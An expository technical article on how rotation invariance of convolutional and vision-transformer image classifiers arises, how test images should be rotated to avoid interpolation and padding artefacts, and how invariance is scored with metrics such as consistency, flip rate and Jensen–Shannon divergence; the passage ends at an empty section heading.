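# Rotation invariance of convolutional and transformer image classifiers, and how it is scored

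## What does it mean for an image classifier to be invariant to rotation?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "tumour" or "spiral galaxy". It is invariant to rotation if turning the image in its own plane leaves the output unchanged. Most image classifiers in use are neural networks, either convolutional networks or vision transformers, and neither standard design guarantees this property. Training may make a network nearly invariant, perhaps only for some classes and angles, so the degree of invariance has to be measured. Several competing scores exist, partly because more than one quantity in a network could count as its output.

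### From pixels to a label

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, split a classifier f into two functions that run one after the other, f(x) = f2(f1(x)), where x is the image. The feature extractor f1 does most of the work. It turns the image into a vector of numbers z, the embedding, which in ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 entries. The classification layer f2 multiplies z by a matrix W and adds a constant vector, which yields one number per class. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits l into positive numbers that sum to one:

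p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The predicted class is the one with the largest p, and that value is the model's confidence. Rotating the image may change the embedding, the confidence or the predicted class, and it can change one of them without changing the others.

### Rotation groups, invariance and equivariance

A group of rotations is a set in which applying any two rotations in succession gives another rotation in the set, and every rotation has an inverse in the set. C4 contains the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, C8 contains the multiples of 45 degrees, and the continuous rotation group contains every angle. The orbit of an image x under a group G is the set of all its rotated versions gx, for g in G. It contains four images under C4 and eight under C8, or fewer if a nonzero rotation in the group leaves the image unchanged.

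A classifier is invariant under G if

f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every g in G,

which amounts to giving one answer per orbit. Equivariance is the more general property

f(gx) = g f(x),

where the g on the right acts on outputs. *Equivariant neural networks and equivarification* (2019) gives a small example under C4: a network that reports a digit together with its orientation. If an image yields (7, 90), the same image after a further quarter turn must yield (7, 180). Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output. Every invariant function is thus equivariant, while the reverse fails, as *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes.

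In a network's inner layers, equivariance is usually more useful than invariance. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) explains that a later layer cannot determine from invariant features alone whether those features are in the right spatial arrangement. For example, eye and mouth detectors that discarded all orientation information would respond identically to a normal face and to a face with its mouth turned sideways.

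### Why neither architecture is invariant by construction

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each with a set of small filters. A filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The first layer places each filter over every position in the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's maps, and the network commonly averages each final map over all positions to obtain the embedding. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, shifting the image only shifts the maps, except near the edges, and the averaging removes most of the shift's effect.

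Convolution is equivariant to translation but generally not to rotation. Take a two-by-two filter with −1 in both left cells and +1 in both right cells. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, it gives 2. If the patch is rotated by 90 degrees so that the bright half is on top, the filter gives 0, and if it is rotated by 180 degrees, the filter gives −2. Cohen and Welling derive the general rule: filtering a rotated image gives the same map as filtering the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way and then rotating the result. A filter that changes when rotated will therefore produce different values, and averaging over positions does not remove the difference. However, if the network learns every filter in all four orientations, rotating the image by 90 degrees only rotates the maps and changes their order, so the stack of maps is equivariant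 to these rotations. Ordinary training may produce such sets of filters but does not guarantee them, while some architectures build them in.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide. At that patch size, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies it by one learned matrix to get a patch embedding. It adds a positional encoding, a learned vector that depends on the patch's place in the grid, to each patch embedding. It also puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. Each self-attention layer then updates every vector using a weighted average over the whole sequence, with weights that depend on how well pairs of vectors match. The final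 state of the class token is the image's embedding.

Self-attention on its own ignores order, so shuffling the input vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way. *Harmformer* (Karella, Harmanec and colleagues, 2024) explains why this does not make the whole transformer equivariant to rotation, even though a rotation is roughly a shuffling of pixels. Self-attention is equivariant to shuffling patches, but rotation acts on pixels, and two steps before the first attention layer break the symmetry.

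The patch embedding is one part of a vision transformer whose output changes when the image is rotated. As Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, programmers typically implement it as a convolution whose filters are as wide as a patch and move one full patch at a time. The arithmetic of the two-by-two filter therefore applies here too. After a quarter turn, each patch lands on another cell of the grid with its contents rotated, and the learned matrix maps those contents to a different vector. After a 45-degree turn, the grid divides the image into different patches.

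The positional encoding can also break rotation invariance. Fu and colleagues give the C4 orbit of a grid position (i, j), meaning the positions it reaches under quarter turns, as (i, j), (j, N−1−i), (N−1−i, N−1−j) and (N−1−j, i), where N is the number of patches per side. In a 14-by-14 grid, the orbit of the corner (0, 0) is (0, 0), (0, 13), (13, 13) and (13, 0). A standard transformer learns a separate vector for each of these four corners, so a piece of sky that moves from one corner to the next has a different vector added to it. Deleting the encoding is a poor remedy because, as *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) points out, plain self-attention then treats the image as an unordered set, which would make the output the same for any rearrangement of the patches.

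Convolutional networks start with more built-in structure than transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues list locality, two-dimensional neighbourhoods and equivariance to shifts as properties of every convolutional layer, while a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. None of these properties concerns rotation, so they give no reason to expect either family to be more rotation invariant.

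### Stable features, stable predictions, correct predictions

If the features are invariant, so are the predictions. Suppose f1(gx) = f1(x). Then

f(gx) = f2(f1(gx)) = f2(f1(x)) = f(x).

A classifier's output can be invariant to rotation even when its embedding is not, as Kvinge and colleagues also prove. Suppose the embedding is z = (a, b) and the logits for two classes are a and −a. An upright image has the embedding (1, 4) and its rotated copy has (1, −4). These embeddings are far apart, but they differ only in b, which the classification layer does not use. The logits are therefore (1, −1) for both images, and the class and the confidence of 0.88 stay the same. If the rotated copy had the embedding (3, 4) instead, the class would still stay the same, but the confidence would rise above 0.99.

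In some networks, the embedding can change without changing the logits. A ResNet50 with 1,000 classes maps an embedding of 2,048 numbers to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the embedding have no effect on the logits. The smallest of the original vision transformers has an embedding of 768 numbers and may have no such direction, but its predicted class can still stay the same when the logits change.

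Stable features matter in their own right because other programs often reuse the embedding and discard the original classification layer, as is normal in digital pathology. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (Elphick, Turajlic and Yang, 2024) rotated patches of kidney tumour tissue in steps of 15 degrees and compared the embeddings from twelve large pathology models. Averaged over the angles, the share of a patch's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same ranged from 0.53 for Virchow to 0.85 for PathDino. The test used no classification layer, so a classifier trained on Virchow's embedding may or may not inherit the instability.

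A classifier can be invariant to rotation without being correct. One that answers "cat" with full confidence for every image is useless, yet it satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every rotation, and its features can be constant too. It would get a perfect score on any measure that only compares a model's outputs with one another. Kvinge and colleagues tested convolutional networks with random, untrained weights under C8 and found their softmax outputs far more invariant than those of trained networks, including networks designed for rotation. The untrained networks' embeddings, scaled by the typical distance between unrelated images, were markedly less invariant. The likely explanation is that an untrained network hardly responds to its input.

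A classifier's accuracy on rotated images does not show whether its predictions stay the same under rotation. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 upright images and on 80 of the same 100 after a quarter turn. It may be right on the same 80 both times, or 20 answers may have gone from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right, so that the prediction changed on 40 images while the accuracy stayed the same. However, if the predicted class never changes and the true label does not depend on orientation, accuracy must be the same on rotated and upright images, whether it is 95% or 10%.

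### Where invariance helps and where it destroys information

Rotation invariance is useful when orientation depends only on how an image was taken. Tissue lies at an arbitrary angle on a microscope slide, and *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans and colleagues, 2018) builds on the observation that such images are inherently symmetric under rotation and reflection. Galaxies also have no upright position in the sky. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) was an early use of that symmetry, and *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a classifier for the Roman space telescope. *Fanaroff-Riley classification of radio galaxies using group-equivariant convolutional neural networks* (Scaife and Porter, 2021) examined confidence as well as predicted class,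 and found that confidence varied less with orientation in networks that build in the symmetry.

Turning an overhead photograph only imitates a different heading of the aircraft, so the correct answer to a question about its content should usually stay the same. *TDBench* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about such images, gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly at all four quarter turns. It warns that this rule would be inappropriate for ordinary front-view photographs, where orientation carries meaning.

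Rotating an image sometimes changes its correct label. A 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a road arrow pointing left becomes one pointing right. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) identifies left-turn and right-turn signs as ones that get mixed up when training images are rotated or flipped.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the minimum error that invariance imposes on a classifier. An invariant classifier must give one label to a whole orbit, so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common label there and misclassifying the images with any other label. In printed digits with ten equally frequent classes, 6 and 9 share their orbits, so the classifier must misclassify half of the images in those two classes, or 10% of all images. An ordinary convolutional network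 recognised 95% of the printed 6s and 96% of the 9s, while a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images recognised 63% and 76%. Those figures are better than the predicted 50%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that in some fonts a turned 9 is not quite a 6. The two digits are easier to tell apart in handwriting, where the invariant network reached 94% and 95%. Its largest loss there was on the digit 2 (92%, against 99% for the ordinary network), which Wang and colleagues attribute to mirror images rather than rotation.

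There is a large middle ground between helpful and harmful symmetry, which Wang and colleagues call extrinsic, where the rotated image keeps its meaning but never occurs in the data, like an upside-down 4. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reports that building in such a symmetry may aid learning, but Wang and colleagues show that it can also hurt. In a robot sorting task with left and right marked by shades of grey, a policy with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an unconstrained one.

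Most everyday photographs belong in this middle ground. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, contains very few upside-down dogs or vehicles, so rotating a picture can sharply reduce accuracy. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) rotated ImageNet pictures by 90 degrees and found that accuracy dropped by 55% for vehicles, 50% for buildings and 45% for hoofed mammals, but only 4% for invertebrates, which appear in the training pictures at many angles. Low invariance on vehicles is a defect only when they may not appear upright, such as when the camera can tilt.

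### A few degrees, all angles and a new viewpoint

Cameras are usually tilted by only a few degrees, so handling tilt requires much less than invariance to every angle. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes training with rotations of 1 to 30 degrees as helpful for most classification tasks, and large rotations as usually unsafe for text and digits. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) likewise restricts rotations of digits to angles below some limit U.

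Rotations of up to 20 degrees do not form a group, because two of them can combine into a larger rotation. Suppose a classifier gave the same answer after any such rotation of any image, including one already rotated. Its answer would then also stay the same after a 40-degree rotation, which is two rotations of 20 degrees, and after nine rotations of 20 degrees, which turn a 6 into a 9. A classifier that distinguishes the two digits must change its answer somewhere between them, so invariance to small rotations can hold only near the orientations at which objects normally appear. For transformers, *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) examines whether small rotations cause only small changes in the positional encoding, which is a more modest question than whether the model is invariant.

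Rotation here means rotation in the image plane, which happens when a camera rolls about the line along which it points. Zaheer and colleagues observe that photographs are flat projections of three-dimensional scenes, and that the projection preserves orientation about this one axis. If the photographer instead walks around a car, the door comes into view, the headlights disappear, and no rearrangement of the old pixels produces the new picture. For this change of viewpoint, gx cannot be computed from a single photograph x, so the equation f(gx) = f(x) does not apply. A classifier can therefore satisfy the equation exactly for every in-plane angle and still fail to recognise the car from behind.

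## How should test images be rotated?

The equation f(gx) = f(x) requires a rotated image gx, but a digital image is a grid of pixels, and only quarter turns map a square grid onto itself. At every other angle, software has to estimate pixel values that the original does not contain and fill the empty corners. A change in the classifier's output may then come from the rotation or from these side effects. The choice of rotation procedure can change a reported accuracy by 15 percentage points and reverse the ranking of two training methods.

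### Inverse mapping and interpolation

To rotate an image, software goes through the pixels of the output one at a time and computes where each came from, a step that Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, write out in full. For a counterclockwise rotation by an angle t, the output pixel at (x', y'), measured from the centre, takes its value from the source point

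x = x' cos t + y' sin t, y = −x' sin t + y' cos t.

Working backwards from each output pixel gives it exactly one source point in the input image. Moving the input pixels forwards and rounding their new positions would leave some output pixels empty.

The source point usually falls between pixels. At 30 degrees, the output pixel (10, 2) comes from the point (9.66, −3.27). Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which is (10, −3). Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels. If the source point lies a fraction a of the way from the left pair to the right pair and a fraction b of the way from the bottom pair to the top pair, its value is

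(1−a)(1−b) p_bottom-left + a(1−b) p_bottom-right + (1−a)b p_top-left + ab p_top-right.

In the example, a is 0.66 and b is 0.73, so the closest pixel contributes 48% and the other three contribute 25%, 18% and 9%. Bicubic interpolation uses the 16 surrounding pixels and gives some of them negative weights, which keeps edges sharper but can leave faint halos.

Bilinear interpolation blurs the image most where the source point falls midway between four pixels, and not at all where it falls exactly on a pixel. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps the contrast but makes straight edges jagged. Rotation can also cause aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid reappears as a false, coarser pattern. A square grid can represent finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows, so a 45-degree rotation may turn diagonal detail into horizontal detail that is too fine for the grid. Downsampling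 layers inside the network can also cause aliasing, even when the input image has none.

Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, measured how much the interpolation affects accuracy. They rotated the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, in one-degree steps. For a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, they recorded the average accuracy over all angles and the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images the network classifies correctly at every angle.

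| Rotations in training | Average accuracy (%): nearest / bilinear / bicubic | Worst-case accuracy (%): nearest / bilinear / bicubic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 / 40.1 / 42.8 | 0.8 / 1.3 / 2.2 |
| Random, nearest-neighbour | 80.5 / 76.0 / 79.5 | 45.5 / 44.7 / 50.5 |
| Hardest of ten random, bilinear | 61.7 / 68.5 / 68.0 | 37.0 / 50.2 / 49.7 |

Both networks trained on rotated images have their highest average accuracy with the interpolation used in training. Worst-case accuracy is 8.5 points higher with random rotations than with the hardest-of-ten method under nearest-neighbour interpolation, but 5.5 points lower under bilinear. If a paper reports only one of these interpolations, that choice determines which method looks better. Mixing all three interpolations in training brought the average accuracies within two points of one another, but worst-case accuracy still ranged from 37.0% to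 49.5%.

The choice of interpolation still matters at higher resolution. Gandikota and colleagues tested a ResNet50, trained without rotations, on 224 by 224 pixel bird photographs from CUB-200. It scored 77.4% on upright images, but its average over all angles was 37.7% with nearest-neighbour interpolation, 52.5% with bilinear and 51.9% with bicubic. Nearest-neighbour interpolation thus accounts for about 15 of the 40 points by which accuracy fell in that test. Bilinear and bicubic give similar results at this size, so the main thing to avoid is nearest-neighbour, which was the default for rotation in the PyTorch library they used.

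Rotating a test image also tilts the traces of its JPEG compression, which works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid in the decoded picture. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate the angle of rotated photographs and found that some of them used this grid to do so. One network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer saved the rotated test images as JPEG again, which added an upright grid over the tilted one. Those networks were trained to find the angle and ordinary classifiers are not, so the effect on an invariance test is probably smaller. Saving both the upright and the rotated images again at the same JPEG quality is still an easy precaution.

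### Empty corners

A square image and its rotated copy overlap in an octagon. The four triangles left over at the corners of the frame have no source pixels. If the frame has sides of length 1 and h is the longest side of each triangle, the two shorter sides are h sin t and h cos t. By symmetry, all eight sides of the octagon also have length h. Each side of the frame consists of one octagon side and two shorter triangle sides, so h(1 + sin t + cos t) = 1. Subtracting the area of the four triangles, 2h² sin t cos t, from the area of the frame leaves

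share of the frame kept = 2 / (1 + sin t + cos t), for t from 0 to 90 degrees.

The filler in the corners of a rotated square image takes up 7% of the frame at 10 degrees, 15% at 30 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees, then shrinks to nothing at 90. A classifier affected by the filler but not by the rotation itself would therefore show dips in accuracy at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees that look like sensitivity to orientation.

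Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which are usually filled with black, as in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019). This adds slanted, high-contrast edges. The term "black" is also ambiguous, because many pipelines subtract the training set's average colour from each image, and a zero inserted after that step represents the average colour. The common alternative is to mirror the image at its border, which avoids the dark edges but bends lines and may duplicate objects.

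Rotation leaves empty corners in an image, and the choice of filler for them affects the results. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*) tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts. A standard network scored 60.8% with black filler and 66.4% with mirrored filler. Networks trained on such transformations scored 91.1% when tested with the filler used in training. With the other filler, the black-trained network scored 87.7% and the mirror-trained network 88.4%. The black-trained network's gap between fillers widened to 19 points when Engstrom and colleagues chose the most harmful transformation for each image.

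They also tested whether the loss of corner content explains the drop in accuracy, by placing each image on a black canvas large enough to keep all of it in frame and retraining the networks on these padded images. On ImageNet, random transformations still reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 46.6%, a larger drop than without the canvas (76.0% to 63.4%), so lost content is not the main cause. *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) also pads images with enough zeros to keep them whole at any angle. However, this padding gives every image a black border whose tilt networks can detect and use. When Woehrer replaced cropping with black padding, one angle estimator's average error fell from 1.24 to 0.86 degrees, though another's did not change.

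### Four ways around the artefacts

Using only multiples of 90 degrees avoids interpolation and filler, because a quarter turn of a square image only rearranges its pixels. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) restricts its rotations to 90, 180 and 270 degrees for this reason. However, if a network downsamples by a factor that does not divide the image size, a quarter turn changes which pixels fall into the same patch. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) gives this as the reason that scores shifted by up to 1.3 points for a network designed to be exactly equivariant to quarter turns.

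Testing only at quarter turns also doesn't measure accuracy at the angles between them. Gandikota and colleagues tested a network that pools its features over four quarter-turned copies of the image. This makes it exactly invariant under C4, the group of quarter turns, so it would get a perfect invariance score on a C4 test. Its accuracy was 93.6% on upright CIFAR-10 images, and hence at every quarter turn, but averaged only 66.5% over all angles with bilinear interpolation.

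A circular mask lets the tester use any rotation angle. The tester rotates the image, then blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, and does the same to the upright original. Both images then have the same outline. *TSS* (2020), a method for proving that predictions withstand rotation, masks every input this way, so the choice of padding doesn't matter. The circle keeps π/4 (78.5%) of a square frame, so the mask removes more of the image than rotation by any single angle would. The classifier's training data may also have contained no round images, and the mask does not remove the effects of interpolation.

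Cropping from a larger original fills the corners with real image content. The original must be at least 224 × √2, or about 317, pixels wide for a tester to cut a 224-pixel square at any angle. The rotated crop then includes content that the upright crop left out, up to 17% of the frame at 45 degrees, so the two inputs are not strictly rotations of each other. Applying the circular mask to both crops solves this.

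If no larger original exists, the tester can cut the largest upright square out of the rotated image and enlarge it to full size. For a rotation angle t, the square's sides are 1 / (sin t + cos t) times those of the original image. The square keeps 75% of the picture's area at 10 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees, where resizing it enlarges every object by a factor of 1.41. Zoom then varies with the angle, so a classifier that is sensitive to object size will seem sensitive to rotation.

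### Resizing, cropping and rotating in order

Standard ImageNet testing often resizes a photograph so its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops the central 224 × 224 pixels. For a square photograph, a 45-degree rotation after the crop leaves 17% of the image as filler. Rotating between the two steps leaves 7% at 45 degrees and none up to about 9 degrees, because the crop removes most of the empty area. Two papers can therefore both report "45-degree rotation with black padding" but test different images.

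Rotating the full-size photograph before shrinking it also reduces interpolation blur, which is about one pixel wide at the original resolution and becomes narrower than a pixel after shrinking. Woehrer rotates the image on an expanded canvas, then crops it, then resizes it. The upright images should go through the same crop and resizing as the rotated ones, or the comparison will include a difference in framing.

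### Separating rotation from artefact

Applying the mask to upright images measures how much the mask alone lowers accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, then 86% is the fair baseline for masked, rotated images.

Another control is to rotate each image by t and then back by −t. The result is upright and has the same area of filler as the rotated version, but it has been interpolated twice. It differs from the original because, as Fischer and colleagues explain, rotating by γ and then by β with interpolation gives a different image from rotating once by β + γ. They estimated the size of this difference after applying a circular mask and a slight blur to reduce it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, its Euclidean length was almost always at most 0.55 for 99% of CIFAR-10 images, which is about 0.01 per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image.

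Suppose a classifier scores 90% on the original images, 84% after they are rotated and then rotated back, and 70% on the rotated images. Roughly 6 points of the loss then come from artefacts and 14 from orientation. The 6 is probably too high, because the images that are rotated back are interpolated twice and the rotated images only once. Double interpolation may itself lower accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues took a network trained on random rotations and added a step that turns each test image to a standard orientation. The network's average accuracy under bilinear interpolation fell from 76.0% to 69.3%, which they suspect happened because it had not seen doubly interpolated images in training.

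To avoid the second rotation, the tester can blur the upright images until they are only as sharp as the rotated ones, and use them as the reference. Sharpness can be measured, for instance, by the average difference between neighbouring pixels. A uniform blur only approximates the uneven blur of bilinear rotation, and it cannot reproduce the jagged edges caused by nearest-neighbour interpolation.

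Quarter turns provide a more exact control. Rotating a square image by 100 degrees about its centre gives the same pixels as rotating it by 10 degrees and then making a quarter turn. The versions at 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees therefore have the same blur and filler, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from orientation. This comparison needs no extra images if the step between test angles divides evenly into 90 degrees, as 5, 10 and 15 do but 20 does not.

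### Choosing angles and plotting the curve

The spacing between test angles should depend on how the classifier will be used and which score is reported. For a camera that tilts by at most 10 degrees, a grid with 15-degree steps contains no relevant angle except zero. If accuracy varies smoothly with angle, a finer grid changes the average little, but adding angles can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. Engstrom and colleagues tested 31 angles, spaced two degrees apart from −30 to 30 degrees, and found that the angles that fooled ImageNet classifiers often lay in separate ranges with correctly classified angles between them, so a coarse grid can miss whole ranges of errors.

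Testers also have to decide whether to include zero degrees among the rotations. The prediction at zero degrees always matches the original prediction because the image is the same, so including it raises any consistency score below 100%. For example, a classifier that keeps its original prediction on 60% of images at each of 90, 180 and 270 degrees scores 60% without zero degrees and 70% with it.

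A single average over all angles also hides the angles at which a classifier fails. For example, three classifiers tested at 24 angles, 15 degrees apart, could all average 80% accuracy. The first is right on 80% of images at every angle. The second reaches 100% at the four quarter turns and 76% at the other angles. The third reaches 100% within 60 degrees of upright and 68% beyond. The third is the best choice for a tilting camera, but only the first would have an accuracy on tissue slides that doesn't depend on how the slide is turned.

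*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* plots accuracy every 15 degrees for three networks that process image patches as sequences, using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The accuracy of Spectral VMamba, which was designed for rotation invariance, was stable at multiples of 90 degrees but dropped sharply between them. The test used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which may have made these drops larger. Interpolation cannot be the whole explanation, because EQ-VMamba, the paper's own equivariant network, lost clearly less accuracy on the same rotated images.

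## How is invariance scored from a classifier's predictions?

The most direct way to score invariance is to give a classifier an image and its rotated copy and compare the two outputs. This works for any architecture because it needs no access to the network's inner layers. Some scores use only whether the answer is correct, some use the predicted class, and some use the probabilities of all classes.

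In an invented example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs sees five images, each upright and after a quarter turn. It answers "cat" whenever it gives "cat" a probability above 0.5.

| Image | True class | P(cat), upright | P(cat), rotated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.60 | stays correct |
| 2 | dog | 0.70 | 0.70 | stays wrong |
| 3 | cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | correct, then wrong |
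| 4 | dog | 0.60 | 0.20 | wrong, then correct |
| 5 | dog | 0.10 | 0.80 | correct, then wrong |

### Accuracy drop and retained accuracy

Accuracy drop is the accuracy on upright images minus the accuracy on rotated ones. Retained accuracy is the accuracy on rotated images divided by the accuracy on upright ones. Computing either score requires labels. The example classifier gets three of five upright images right and two of five rotated ones, so its accuracy drop is 20 percentage points and its retained accuracy is 0.67.

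Suppose rotating the test images lowers classifier A's accuracy from 90% to 72% and classifier B's from 60% to 51%. A loses 18 points and retains 0.80 of its accuracy, while B loses 9 points and retains 0.85. B looks more invariant on both scores, although A is still right far more often on rotated images. The two scores can also rank classifiers differently. A classifier that falls from 40% to 28% loses fewer points than A (12) but also retains a smaller fraction of its accuracy (0.70).

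Neither score accounts for lucky guesses. If the task has two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A then kept 22 of the 40 points by which it beat guessing, or 0.55, and B kept 1 of 10, or 0.10. B scored well only because it started just 10 points above guessing. A classifier that guesses at random gets perfect scores, with no accuracy drop and 1.00 retained.

One network can classify altered images more accurately than another and still lose more accuracy when images are altered. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested ImageNet classifiers on 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and divided each result by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. ResNet-50's error on the damaged images averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, but its increase in error over clean images averaged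 105% of AlexNet's. Rotation was not among the 15, but the same calculations work for any change to the image.

In the example, three of the five answers change, but the number of correct answers changes by only one because new errors and corrected ones cancel out. If the accuracy is a on upright images and b on rotated ones, the share of unchanged answers can lie anywhere from a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|. That range is 62% to 82% for classifier A and 11% to 91% for classifier B. The range is wider for weaker classifiers, so their accuracy drop is a poorer measure of their stability.

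### Consistency

Consistency measures that stability directly. It is the share of images whose predicted class is the same before and after rotation:

consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(gx_i) = ŷ(x_i)],

where ŷ is the predicted class, N is the number of images and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, only images 1 and 2 keep their class, so consistency is 40%. Image 2 counts in the classifier's favour even though the answer is wrong both times. Consistency needs no labels, so a tester can compute it on any collection of images.

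A classifier that picks among K classes at random predicts the same class for an image and its rotated copy 1/K of the time, which is 50% for two classes and 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If it favours some classes, the chance level is the sum of the squares of each class's share of the predictions. A tumour detector that outputs "healthy" at random 90% of the time reaches 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A consistency of 85% would therefore be a good result on ImageNet but barely above chance for that detector.

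When a test uses several angles, testers usually compare the prediction for each rotated image with the prediction for the upright one and average the results. Suppose one network predicts "cat" for an upright image and "dog" at the other three quarter turns, while another predicts a different label at each of the four orientations. Both score zero by this method. If testers instead compare every pair of orientations, the first network's predictions match in three of six pairs and the second's in none. Comparison with the upright image makes sense for photographs, which have a normal orientation, but comparing all pairs is better for images of tissue slides and galaxies, which have none.

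### The flip rate of ImageNet-P

Consistency compares a rotated image with the original, but a classifier in a moving camera sees a series of slightly different images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to test this case. It turns each ImageNet validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, and in the rotation sequences each frame is a slightly turned version of the one before. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different predicted classes. For m sequences of n frames,

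FP = 1/(m(n−1)) Σ_i Σ_{j≥2} 1[ŷ(x_j^(i)) ≠ ŷ(x_{j−1}^(i))],

where x_j^(i) is frame j of sequence i. The flip rate is this number divided by AlexNet's flip probability on the same sequences.

Hendrycks and Dietterich report that AlexNet changed its answer at 13.10% of the steps in the rotation sequences. ResNet-50 had a flip rate of 52%, meaning it changed its answer 52% as often as AlexNet, or at about 6.8% of steps. A classifier guessing at random among 1,000 classes would change its answer at 99.9% of steps and have a flip rate of about 760%.

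The flip rate reflects frequent changes of answer between consecutive frames but largely misses lasting departures from the original answer. If a classifier changes its answer once, halfway through a 31-frame sequence, its flip probability is only 1/30, or 3.3%, although about half of the frames disagree with the original. A classifier that alternates between two answers on every frame also disagrees with the original about half the time, but its flip probability is 100%.

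Dividing by AlexNet's result makes scores for different kinds of change comparable. AlexNet's prediction flipped at only 4.89% of steps when the brightness varied, so in a plain average the brightness test would count for much less than the rotation test. For rotation alone, the division scales every network's score by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change. *RobustART* (2021), a later robustness benchmark, averages the flip probabilities without dividing them.

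Hendrycks and Dietterich also scored changes in the order of the five most likely classes. If the top two classes swap places, the distance is 2, and if all five reverse their order, it is 12. A class that drops from fifth place to sixth adds 1, and falling further adds nothing more. Under rotation, ResNet-50 flipped slightly less often than VGG-19, an older convolutional network (52% of AlexNet's rate against 54%), but its top five changed more (73% of AlexNet's distance against 67%), so the two measures rank these networks differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against using class probabilities because networks differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

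### Divergence between probabilities

Other scores do compare the probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the upright output p and the rotated output q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

It is zero if the outputs are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order: for image 1 in the example it is 0.33 from upright to rotated and 0.56 the other way. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes both problems by comparing each output with their average m = (p + q)/2:

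JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The score lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693) and requires no labels. The five images score 0.097, 0, 0.005, 0.086 and 0.275, with a mean of 0.093.

JS divergence can disagree with consistency on a single image. Image 3 changes class but has a divergence of only 0.005, because both outputs are close to a tie. Image 1 keeps its class but has a divergence nearly 20 times as large. The scores can disagree because JS divergence tests f(gx) = f(x) on the softmax output, while consistency tests it on the predicted class. The softmax version of the G-empirical equivariance deviation also tests it on the softmax output.

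A classifier can get a perfect JS score without having learned anything, because the divergence is always zero if it gives every class the same probability for every image. Untrained networks look invariant for much the same reason.

Some researchers compare the logits instead. In *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026) define a rotation consistency index as the Euclidean distance between the logits of an upright image and its rotated copy, so a lower score means more consistent logits. On galaxy images, their invariant network scored 0.27 and a widely used type of equivariant network scored 0.82, although the equivariant network was slightly more accurate (84.4% against 83.3%). The index is not normalised, so doubling all of a network's logits doubles its score without changing any prediction. The threefold difference could therefore reflect the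 size of the logits as well as their stability.

### Effective invariance

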